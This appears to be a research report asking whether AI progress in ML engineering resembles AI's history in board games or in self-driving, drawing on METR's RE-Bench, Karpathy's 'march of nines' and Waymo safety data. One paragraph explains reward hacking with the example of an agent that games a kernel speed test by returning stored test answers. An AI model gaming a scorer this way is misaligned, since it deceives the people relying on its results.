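# Does AI's record in machine-learning engineering look like its record in games or in self-driving?

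## The question and the two histories behind it

Machine-learning (ML) engineering is the practical work of building and improving machine-learning systems. ML engineers write the code that trains a model, make that code run faster, set up experiments to compare versions, and look for the fault when a training run that was going well starts producing nonsense. Deciding which scientific questions to test is usually called research, though in practice the two jobs overlap.

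The pace at which AI takes over ML engineering matters because an AI system that speeds up this work helps to build its own successor, which may speed the work up again. ML engineering is the part of AI development where such a loop could plausibly begin, because nearly all of the work happens on a computer, its product is code, and much of its success or failure can be measured within minutes or days. Building data centres and choosing a research direction lack this combination of features.

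This report asks whether AI's results in ML engineering from 2024 to 2026 look more like its record in games or in self-driving. In several board games, AI systems passed the best human players soon after they first beat a professional. Self-driving cars gave convincing demonstrations many years ago but still cannot replace drivers at scale. If ML engineering follows the pattern of games, AI would go from first matching an expert to beating every human within a few years, and the result would hold without restrictions. If it follows the pattern of self-driving, AI would perform impressively in demonstrations but then need a decade or more to become reliable enough to replace people.

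### Four basic terms

Most of the evidence concerns language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text or code in reply. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, running code and using tools, with little or no human help. In ML engineering, an agent edits a training script, runs it, reads the error message and edits the script again, whereas a plain chatbot would only suggest the edits.

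A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the model writes a short search request, and the scaffold runs the search and returns the results to the model. The same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another, so a test score always reflects both the model and the scaffold.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. Similar kernels blur the background in video calls by repeating the same arithmetic on many pixels, many times a second. Training a large model means running a fairly small set of kernels an enormous number of times, so engineers will spend weeks making one of them a few per cent faster.

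An automatic scorer is a program that runs a proposed solution and returns a number, such as its speed or error, without human judgment. For a driving licence, a computer can score the multiple-choice theory test, but the practical test requires an examiner's judgment. A kernel suits an automatic scorer well because a program can time it and check its output against a known answer.

### Games: decades of climbing, then a short last stretch

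*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the pace of AI, estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to a level above every human. The estimate uses Elo ratings, which rise and fall with a player's results. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest that any human had held by 2020 was 2882. A program from 1957 played at roughly 800, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for the figure. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list of chess computers, when the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851.

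A player who leads by *d* Elo points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, so Rybka's 51-point lead over Kasparov gives it an expected score of about 57%. That margin is thin, and computers and people earned most of their ratings against separate sets of opponents, so 2006 is an approximate date. The more famous date is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in a match under tournament conditions. AI Impacts does not count this as the end of the climb, because winning one match does not show that the machine was the stronger player overall.

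The board game Go took more than 30 years by the same kind of estimate. The first Go program dates from 1968, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, judges that programs had passed human beginners by 1987, though the early records are poor. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a system from the AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, so Grace adds an argument from a later version of AlphaGo, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, or odds of about 8 to 1. Under the Elo model, odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so the later version would have been the favourite against Ke Jie if the May version's odds against him were better than 1 to 8, an 11% chance of winning. Few people would put the May version's chances that low after it won the match.

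The third case is StarCraft, a strategy game in which two players command armies in real time and see only part of the map. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. He starts in 1998, when the game came out and programmers could probably already write a bot that beat a novice. He ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, who finished around 13th in that year's championship circuit. He cautions that a program allowed to give orders faster than a human can will compare better with human players than one held to human speed.

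AI's overall progress doesn't look fast in any of these games. Games have a reputation for sudden AI victories because of the final period in each, between the first win over a professional and the win over the best player alive.

### Driving: from 1986 to the end of 2026

Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early car from Waymo, the self-driving business of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he remembered the drive as perfect and had thought at the time that the product was very close.

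Waymo did not begin removing the safety drivers from its cars until 2020. Driverless rides started in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles two years later, and by November 2026 the company operated in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Other companies left the business in the meantime, including General Motors, which ended the robotaxi service of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024.

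Once Waymo's service worked, it grew quickly. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to TechCrunch figures repeated in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The company reported 15 million rides in 2025, three times the year before, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Human drivers still give far more rides. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (March 2026) puts Uber's passenger trips at more than a million an hour, so Waymo gives about as many rides in a week as Uber does in half an hour. As far as outsiders can tell, the business does not pay for itself yet. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026), although that division also contains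 other ventures.

Waymo's driverless cars already have a better safety record on city streets than human drivers. The company publishes figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower. In building the human benchmark, Waymo gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, raised the injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, and excluded freeways.

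The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published an independent assessment of Waymo's safety in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and gives Waymo a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. According to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*, the data covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles, and the reduction for injury crashes alone was 81%. Waymo's own figure is almost the same. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people did, though on a small sample, as AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports. David Harkey, the institute's president,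 called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

The limits are considerable. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars in Waymo's safety data travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. In November 2026 a passenger in Los Angeles still could not take one to or from the city's main airport. When a car cannot work out what to do, it can stop and get help from remote staff. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 such stops in the state regulator's data for the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 stops per thousand miles, the same as in the previous quarter. Two quarters is a short period, but over those months the need for human help grew in proportion to the miles driven.

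A restriction can return after a company has lifted it, as happened with Waymo's freeway service. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones, then made changes and gradually resumed service from late July. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*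 (2026), Waymo must demonstrate that it has corrected the fault before the regulator will lift the ban. The company pointed out that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The crash statistics can be accurate and the ban still justified, because a car may avoid nearly all the collisions that tired or drunk people cause and still fail in a situation that most drivers would handle easily. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a June 2026 CNN analysis that collected hundreds of alleged cases involving robotaxis, including some in which cars ran red lights or drove into oncoming traffic. Waymo called the cases largely isolated. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns against relying too heavily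 on the mileage totals. He says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so some of the recorded miles were driven by cars that no longer exist in that form.

### One clock for both histories

Games and driving look much the same when timed from the first working machine. Driving has taken 40 years from the Carnegie Mellon truck to 2026, which is less than chess took. But counting from the first performance that impressed an expert, Go took two years and driving has taken twelve so far. Comparisons therefore mislead when they time a game from a program's first win over a professional and driving from its first prototype.

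We can avoid that problem by counting the years in every field from the first expert-level performance under restrictions to better-than-human performance without them. In a game, the restrictions might be a single opponent below the very top or a simpler version of the rules. In driving, they are the mapped district, the roads the company has chosen, and the person on call.

For chess, the count starts in 1988, when Carnegie Mellon's Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game, and ends nine years later with Deep Blue's 1997 match. AI Impacts has doubts about that match, and ending the count at Rybka's 2006 rating instead makes it 18 years. Go took about 19 months. AlphaGo beat its first professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015 and beat Ke Jie in May 2017.

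Poker falls between them. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that takes its question from AI Impacts, traces poker programs one by one. In limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes, the University of Alberta's Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 and then beat a team of six. In 2015 the same university produced Cepheus, which no opponent can expect to beat in the long run. In the no-limit variant, Claudico played professionals to a statistical tie in 2015, and its successor Libratus beat four of them by a wide margin in 2017. Both no-limit programs played one opponent at a time. No program beat professionals at the usual six-player table until 2019.

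| Task | Expert level, under restrictions | Better than humans, without them | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2015 | 2017 | 2 |
| No-limit poker | 2015 | 2017 (two players), 2019 (six players) | 2 to 4 |
| Limit poker | 2007 | 2015 | 8 |
| Chess | 1988 | 1997 (match), 2006 (rating) | 9 to 18 |
| Driving | about 2014 | not yet | 12 so far |

StarCraft is not in the table because its count has no clear end point. Korzekwa places AlphaStar at a broadly high professional level in 2018, and even that rating depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands.

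Chess therefore sits between Go and driving, and "games-like" can mean anything from two years to nine, or to 18 on the strictest reading. This weakens any argument that "it will go the way games went", because a forecaster thinking of Go expects something quite different from one thinking of chess. Slow progress over five or six years would also not by itself rule out a games-like trajectory.

The driving row has the least certain start and end dates in the table. Its start date rests on Karpathy's memory of one smooth ride, and he was unsure when it happened, whereas Deep Thought won its game in public against an opponent who was trying to beat it. If the count starts instead in 2020, when Waymo began to remove its safety drivers, only six years have passed and driving cannot yet count as slower than chess. The end date is also open to dispute. Someone who cares only about crashes on mapped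 city streets could say that driving had passed the average human by 2024, the last year in the insurance institute's data. That would be about ten years after Karpathy's ride, close to the chess figure. Under the rule, the answer is still "not yet" because freeways are closed to the cars again and remote staff step in about four times in every hundred rides. Driving is late even though its standard is easier, since the crash statistics compare it with an average driver, while in games the machine had to beat the best player in the world.

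Applying the rule to ML engineering also means measuring the time between two dates. The first is when an agent beats human experts under four restrictions: working time is limited, someone else has chosen and specified the task, an automatic scorer determines what counts as better, and a person steps in when the agent gets stuck. The second is when agents, with all four restrictions removed, do the work better than any engineer.

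## Why research engineering might follow one history or the other

The wait between those two dates should be short if ML engineering has the features that made the last stretch of progress in games quick, and long if it has those that have delayed self-driving. It has some of both, and the mix varies by task.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) is the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It describes AI companies as splitting their technical work roughly between research scientists, who decide what to test, and research engineers, who build and run the experiments. Research engineering is another name for ML engineering, and it has more in common with games than the research scientists' work does.

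### The case for games: an exact score and cheap practice

A Go program can play against a copy of itself, use the rules to determine who won, and start again. AlphaGo got much of its strength this way. The method is called reinforcement learning. A program makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in those that scored well. The millionth game takes no more computing than the first, and nobody gets hurt when the program loses.

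In a November 2025 post reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2026), Karpathy wrote that this kind of practice requires an AI to be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Work on kernels meets all three conditions because a program can restore the original files and run another timed trial within seconds. A company can use the same timings to test a model and to train it.

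In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a general rule that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help. People agree on what counts as a good solution, a computer can check one within seconds, it can check many at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Speeding up a kernel has all five. Improving a model's training recipe has fewer, because one trial can take hours or weeks and two runs of the same script give slightly different results, and choosing a research direction has almost none.

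Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the tests people have proposed for it. He also notes that tests without the first four properties rarely become popular, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. A task can also be easy to check but hard to solve. A computer can quickly confirm the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but nobody has found a fast way for ordinary computers to find those factors. Factoring doesn't contradict Wei's rule, because the rule covers only tasks that are possible to solve, but this restriction also makes the rule less useful for forecasting. The restriction matters less for kernels, since human engineers keep finding faster ones and we know that the task is possible.

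Another advantage of kernels, which Wei points out for scientific problems in general, is that a model can be useful without generalizing beyond the problem it practised on. Researchers normally test a model on new problems to find out whether it has learned anything general, but someone with one valuable problem needs only a solution to that problem. A kernel that is fast only on one chip and for one size of matrix is still worth having if a company uses that chip and that size all day, whereas a car that can drive only one route is worth much less.

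Money also pushes in this direction. In April 2026, in another post that Willison quotes, Karpathy gave two reasons why AI had improved much faster at code than at writing: tests give code a clear score, and business customers pay more for it, so companies assign more people to it. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), AI researcher Daniel Paleka writes that he thinks every serious AI company is trying to automate one job, AI research and development (R&D), and pursues other skills mainly to raise or earn money. Because the companies already work so hard on automating R&D, he thinks they have probably made most of the easy gains, and he expects progress there to be steadier than in automating other work. If he is right, AI's record in ML engineering would look more like its record in chess than its record in Go.

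The last point in favour of games is that a failed attempt does little harm. Wei observes in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a career in AI research depends on a person's best few works, so someone can have dozens of failed projects and still be among the best in the world. A defender in football, by contrast, can lose a match with a single mistake. Wei was writing about people, but the same reasoning applies to agents that can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 10% success rate and 20 attempts, that is 88%. Driving is more like defending, because every trip has to go well.

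Repeated attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. For a kernel, a timer does this. Without an automatic scorer, an engineer would have to read 20 attempts to find the two or so that work, and might do better to write the code without AI.

### The case for driving: unusual code, costly faults and no single goal

Self-driving cars struggle with situations they rarely meet, and coding agents had a similar problem when Karpathy wrote nanochat in 2025. Nanochat is about 8,000 lines of code covering every step in building a small chatbot like ChatGPT. In his October interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy explained why agents had been of little help. The code trained a model on eight chips at once, and he had written his own routine for combining their results, which the agents kept trying to replace with the standard one. They also added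 safeguards he didn't want and used outdated commands.

Karpathy said agents were good at code that appears often on the internet and poor at code that nobody had written before. Patel pointed out that this matters a lot for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development, because new AI methods are new code almost by definition. Karpathy agreed that this was one reason he expected slower progress than others did.

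Failures in ML engineering vary enormously in how much damage they do. A bad kernel wastes a few seconds on one chip, while a fault in the code for a company's largest training run can waste weeks on thousands of chips. The worst faults let the run finish but leave the model somewhat worse than it should have been, and nobody can tell why.

Large training runs also have no equivalent of winning a game. A company wants its model to be capable, cheap to run and well behaved, and no single number measures all three. An agent trained on an imperfect score may learn to raise it without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to speed up a kernel could store the correct answers to the test inputs and return them instead of computing them.

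Karpathy has a more basic complaint about training on scores. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning then strengthens every step in those three attempts, including any wrong turns. He compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields only one number to learn from. The problem should get worse as tasks get longer, since an hour's work on a kernel produces many timings, while a month-long project may be judged only once, at the end.

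### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy begins his argument for the driving comparison with his ride in an early Waymo car, which convinced him that the product was close. He says demonstrations of any kind no longer impress him. For some tasks, a demonstration is easy to build but a product is very hard, and he thinks the gap is widest where the consequences of failure are worst.

Karpathy explains the gap by counting nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% has two, and one that works 99.9% has three. In his experience each nine takes the same amount of work, although it removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before. A demonstration at 90% therefore looks nearly finished when most of the work remains. He thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or about two years for each. At that pace a system would need about eight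 years to go from 90% to 99.999%.

Karpathy then extends the argument to software. Mistakes are tolerable in a small program built for fun, but a mistake in production code, which a company's customers depend on, might expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He considers the possible damage almost unlimited, whereas a car crash harms the people nearby. Patel's calculation makes the comparison worse for software. He said a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. An agent writes code constantly, so it would produce seven years' worth of human output much sooner, and a fault that rare would still occur often.

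Karpathy gives no data to show that each nine takes equal work, and the same amount of work could take less time if a company added staff or let AI do part of it. He also didn't count nines to reach his forecast that agents will need about a decade before a company could use one like an employee or an intern. He told Patel that the forecast came from intuition, after some 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

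The biggest gap in Karpathy's argument is that much of ML engineering is not production work in his sense. An experiment on spare chips can fail nine times out of ten without harming anyone. Code that a whole company shares, or that runs its largest training jobs, is much closer to what he had in mind. His argument is therefore strong for that kind of code and weak for experiments, which are also the part of the job that researchers can most easily test.

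### Patel's objections and Karpathy's answers

Patel's main objection was that driving took so long partly because engineers first had to build a system that could recognise what was on the road and had enough common sense to respond to something slightly new, such as a person waving traffic to one side. General models already have much of this ability. Using one in a new field might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

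Karpathy wasn't sure how much language models can do without extra work. He said they still make many mistakes, and he doesn't think they generalise "completely out of the box". But he conceded part of Patel's point: a special-purpose system such as a self-driving car may be harder to build in one respect, because its abilities don't emerge from a larger general effort. How well general models cope with unfamiliar work remains in dispute, and Karpathy's best evidence that they cope badly was the trouble with nanochat.

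Patel also noted that a car must react in a split second, which limits the size of the model it can carry, while an agent working on code can take its time. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, though he expected some time pressure once very large numbers of people use the models. Patel added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed outright, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything in the physical world and that he expected industry to adopt such tools much faster.

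These last two points affect how quickly a good agent would spread, but they don't make an agent reliable, and a company can copy an unreliable one just as cheaply.

Driving also had to deal with law, insurance and public hostility, including people who put traffic cones on Waymo cars to stop them. Karpathy thinks that Waymo, by using remote staff, has moved the human out of sight without removing the need for one. He thinks this part of the analogy also holds, and expects other kinds of AI to have hidden helpers. In ML engineering, the likely candidate is the engineer who quietly repairs an agent's code before anyone counts it as a success.

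### How Karpathy's view changed

Within about two months of the interview, Karpathy had largely changed his mind about coding agents. In October 2025 he had said their work on nanochat was "not net useful", and he preferred autocomplete, which finishes a line of code after the programmer starts it. In November he still wrote about 80% of his code himself, according to Analytics Drift's *Karpathy Declares Vibe Coding Obsolete, Introduces Agentic Engineering*, but by December he was leaving 80% to agents.

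In a February 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He said they could now get through long tasks without losing track, though he added that there were "a number of asterisks". In January, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he said that the models had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that at a talk in April he could not remember when he had last corrected a model. By then he had also let an agent run hundreds of experiments on nanochat, the same project on which agents had earlier been no help.

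His reversal weakens the part of his October argument that relied on unusual code. It deserves some weight because he is a sceptic with experience in both fields. But it is one programmer's impression of his own work, and he published no failure rates with it.

He did not withdraw the march of nines in these statements either. According to Dubach, he said in the April talk that professional developers must keep their earlier quality standards and are "still responsible" for their software. An agent that rarely needs correction may have two nines of reliability, or three. As with early self-driving cars, the system works well enough that people stop checking it carefully, but perhaps not well enough to justify stopping.

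### One faster kernel is useful by itself

Partial success is worth less in driving and games than in ML engineering. A self-driving car that can handle 95% of a journey still needs someone in it the whole way, so the company pays for both the person and the equipment. Waymo's remote staff make partial success worth somewhat more, since one person can presumably help several cars. In a game, a program that finds one brilliant move and then blunders still loses.

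An agent that makes one kernel faster has done something useful, even if it fails at its next ten tasks. An engineer checks the kernel once, and every later training run can use it. If the kernel accounts for a share *q* of a run's time and the agent makes it *r* times as fast, the run gets shorter by a fraction *q*(1 − 1/*r*). For example, if a kernel accounts for 20% of a 60-day run and an agent makes it 1.25 times as fast, the run gets 4% shorter, which saves 2.4 days on every run of that size.

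An example from ordinary software shows the same pattern. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, had an agent look for ways to speed up Liquid, a 20-year-old program the company uses to build web pages. Willison reports that about 120 automated experiments led to 93 small changes, which together made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks. Liquid has 974 automated tests, so the agent could discard changes that broke something. The agent didn't have to understand Shopify's business or maintain Liquid afterwards.

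ML engineering could therefore get much faster while agents are still far from replacing an engineer. In driving, the savings came only in the last stages of the work. But ML engineering has this advantage only if checking an agent's work takes less effort than doing it. In October 2025, Karpathy could have cleaned up what the agents wrote for nanochat, but that would have taken him more effort than the agents saved.

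### Does weakness at whole projects matter?

Paleka makes a broader argument based on partial contributions in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. Paleka argues that companies can get large gains sooner by helping researchers finish each round of work faster than by automating whole projects. Whole projects require taste and good ideas, which nobody knows how to train for, because it takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good. Paleka therefore thinks it is a mistake to forecast the pace of AI research, as many people do, by measuring how long a task AI can complete alone and expecting that length to grow until it covers a whole research project.

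He lists tasks that would do this: turning instructions into code, working out what a researcher meant, running experiments and fixing minor problems, looking for bugs and odd data, and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time. He also thinks they are easy to train for, since companies can generate scored examples, or record what their own staff type and train models to imitate it.

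Almost everything on his list is research engineering as Toner and colleagues describe it, and their workshop provided some support for his view. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company was using internal tools to make about a thousand new reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. But these are anecdotes about tasks that people picked because AI was good at them, and Toner and colleagues also mention a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down.

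Paleka's title claims too much, though. Suppose engineering takes a share *e* of a research project's time, and AI does it *s* times as fast. The project then runs 1 / ((1 − *e*) + *e*/*s*) times as fast. If engineering is half the project and AI does it ten times as fast, the project runs about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did the engineering instantly, the project would still run only twice as fast, because the rest of the time goes to choosing what to test, interpreting results and waiting for experiments to run.

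Waiting matters because some forecasts predict very large speedups. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* discusses the *AI 2027* scenario, in which progress goes from twice its normal speed to 100 times within a few years, and notes that these figures include the time needed to train models. By the formula, a 100-fold speedup requires AI to speed up at least 99% of the process. Faster kernels would help because they shorten the experiments too, but they don't help with choosing which experiments are worth running.

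AI's weakness at whole projects is therefore little evidence of whether research has begun to speed up, but good evidence of how far the speed-up can go before people become the bottleneck.

Paleka argues elsewhere that making a researcher more productive doesn't by itself create a loop, because most researchers work on improving models in general and spend little of their time automating their own job. An AI company can create a loop because it decides which bottlenecks to attack, but Paleka knew of no public studies at the company level. According to The Decoder, agents mainly let Karpathy do more things rather than work faster, and extra projects may or may not bring the next model closer.

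### Five observations that would separate the comparisons

New data may not settle the matter for everyone. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to high levels of automation and the other an early plateau. The groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could fit the same results into its own account. Writing down what each comparison predicts before looking at the results makes it harder to reinterpret them in this way.

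One useful measurement is the crossover, the time budget (total working time on a task) beyond which human experts score higher than agents. If agents win when everyone has two hours but lose when everyone has two days, the crossover lies somewhere in between. If research engineering follows the history of games, the crossover should keep moving to longer budgets until people no longer win at any length.

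Work without an automatic score is probably the hardest test for the games comparison. In an essay that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy predicts that AI may outperform the best experts at tasks with checkable answers but lag at creative and strategic ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a similar pattern in recent tests, with progress mainly where success is easy to verify. If that gap persists, agents could win every timed contest and still meet only part of the definition of a games-like trajectory.

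Slow deployment is the least clear of the five signs, because law or public opinion can hold back a system that works. It supports the comparison with self-driving mainly when a technical failure causes it. One example is the November 2026 ban on Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways, reported by ABC News. The state regulator imposed it after the cars made errors around a construction closure.

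| Observation | If ML engineering is like games | If ML engineering is like driving |
|---|---|---|
| Does the crossover move to longer budgets? | It moves from hours to days to weeks within a few years, then disappears | It stalls at hours or days, and experts keep winning on longer work |
| How fast does reliability rise? | Failures on a given kind of task fall tenfold within months | Each tenfold fall takes about two years, as at Tesla |
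| Do test results carry over to real work? | Agents that win tests also do well in companies' own code, with little help | Test scores climb while engineers still repair or discard much of the output |
| Does unscored work improve too? | It follows scored work after a short delay | It lags by many years, and people keep choosing and judging the projects |
| Do failures slow deployment? | They waste some computing time, and use keeps growing | They lead companies or regulators to restrict agents or bring back supervision |

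## The 2024 contest between agents and human experts under a time limit

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, compared agents with human experts on the same ML engineering tasks at several time budgets. The test was called RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Bench. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of a yearly report on the state of AI. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

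The models that took part are long out of date, but the contest still matters because it is an early case of agents beating experts under a short time limit. The experts did better when the limit was longer, and that result has shaped much of the debate since.

### Seven tasks and one scale

RE-Bench has seven tasks. The table's descriptions are based on those in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later METR paper that reuses the tasks to track how long a task AI can complete.

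| Task | What the agent or expert has to do | What the scorer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training script | Cut the running time of a script that trains a language model further, without changing what it does | Running time |
| Kernel | Write a kernel that computes running totals over 100 billion inputs | Running time |
| Model repair | Restore a language model whose embeddings someone has scrambled | Prediction error on web text |
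| Scaling experiment | Choose the size and training length of a model, using only much smaller trial runs | The chosen model's error, plus the error in predicting it |
| Restricted parts | Build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation | Prediction error on web text |
| Small chatbot | Turn GPT-2, an old and small language model, into a useful chatbot | How often another model prefers its answers |
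| Contest programming | Build a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

Embeddings are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words or parts of words. If they are shuffled, words get mixed up in the model's processing. David Rein, a METR researcher, described the task of repairing such a model in a late 2025 interview on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. An engineer can look for clues to the shuffling in the data or train the model a little further, and some intuition for how neural networks work helps with either approach. Rein said that ML engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well on the RE-Bench tasks.

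The raw results are in seconds, prediction errors and percentages, so METR converted them to a common scale. The code that everyone starts with scores 0. A reference solution, which took an expert much more than eight hours, scores 1. A raw result *x* scores (*x* − *start*) / (*reference* − *start*).

For the two speed tasks, *x* is the logarithm of the running time. If the starting kernel takes 100 seconds and the reference kernel takes 1 second, a kernel that takes 10 seconds scores 0.5. A score of 0.4 corresponds to about 16 seconds and 0.8 to about 2.5 seconds, so doubling the score from 0.4 to 0.8 means making the kernel more than six times as fast. The ratios in the headline result show who was ahead, but they don't convert directly into speed or saved labour.

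### Nobody worked for 32 hours

METR recruited 61 people with professional ML experience, according to its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), a report on a Chinese model later given the same test. Some were contacts of METR's staff, some had applied for a research job there, and others came through outreach to graduate students. METR matched them to tasks in their own areas. They made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per task, and their final scores averaged 0.64.

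METR scored the experts after two hours and again after eight. To get a 16-hour figure, it took the better of two different people's eight-hour results, and for 32 hours it took the best of four. This method, called best-of-*k*, keeps the highest score from *k* separate attempts.

METR split the agents' time into even smaller pieces. DeepSeek-R1 had half an hour per run, so a one-hour budget allowed two runs. At that rate, 32 hours would allow 64. METR adjusted the run length to the model, and gave OpenAI's o1 two-hour runs once the budget was large enough.

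The 32-hour comparison therefore compares the best of four people's eight-hour attempts with the best of 16 or more short runs by an agent. The experts' results improve after eight hours only because the best of four attempts will usually beat a typical one, even if nobody does any more work. METR acknowledges that this may not show how well people would do with more time. It is even weaker evidence about a week-long project, in which an engineer can learn from mistakes made earlier in the week.

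### Why restarting loses to building

A stylised example shows how a crossover can arise. The numbers are invented and have nothing to do with METR's scale. Suppose that the scores of an agent's half-hour runs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most runs score below 1 and a few score much higher. The expected best of *k* independent runs is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*.

To see why, imagine *k* light bulbs that last a year on average and do not wear out with age. The first failure comes after 1/*k* of a year on average. The other bulbs are as good as new, so the next failure comes on average 1/(*k* − 1) of a year later, and so on until the last bulb, which burns for one more year on average. These waits add up to the average life of the longest-lasting bulb, which corresponds to the expected best run. By the same formula, the hundredth run raises the expected best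 by only 0.01.

Suppose a person spends the first hour reading the code and scores nothing, then gains half a point each hour after that because every change builds on the one before.

| Total time | Agent's half-hour runs | Agent's expected best | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 | 2.08 | 0.5 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 3.38 | 3.5 |
| 32 hours | 64 | 4.74 | 15.5 |

The agent leads by about four to one at two hours and loses its lead just before eight. The last row overstates the person's score, because real experts run out of good ideas and do not improve at a constant rate for 32 hours. But anyone who keeps making steady gains will eventually pass an agent that keeps starting from scratch, since the agent has to quadruple its runs to gain about 1.4 more points.

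How much an agent gains from repetition depends on how widely its runs vary, and some of that variation is luck. METR left the scaling experiment out of its comparison for DeepSeek-R1 because models often did well on it by happening to pick good numbers, which gave best-of-*k* an unfair advantage. Taking the best of several runs can also hide unreliability. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 research and engineering tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The strongest model led the weakest by 0.237 on the average of the three attempts, but by only 0.122 on the best of the three. The average is more relevant to the comparison with driving, where every trip has to go well.

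### What happened in single long attempts

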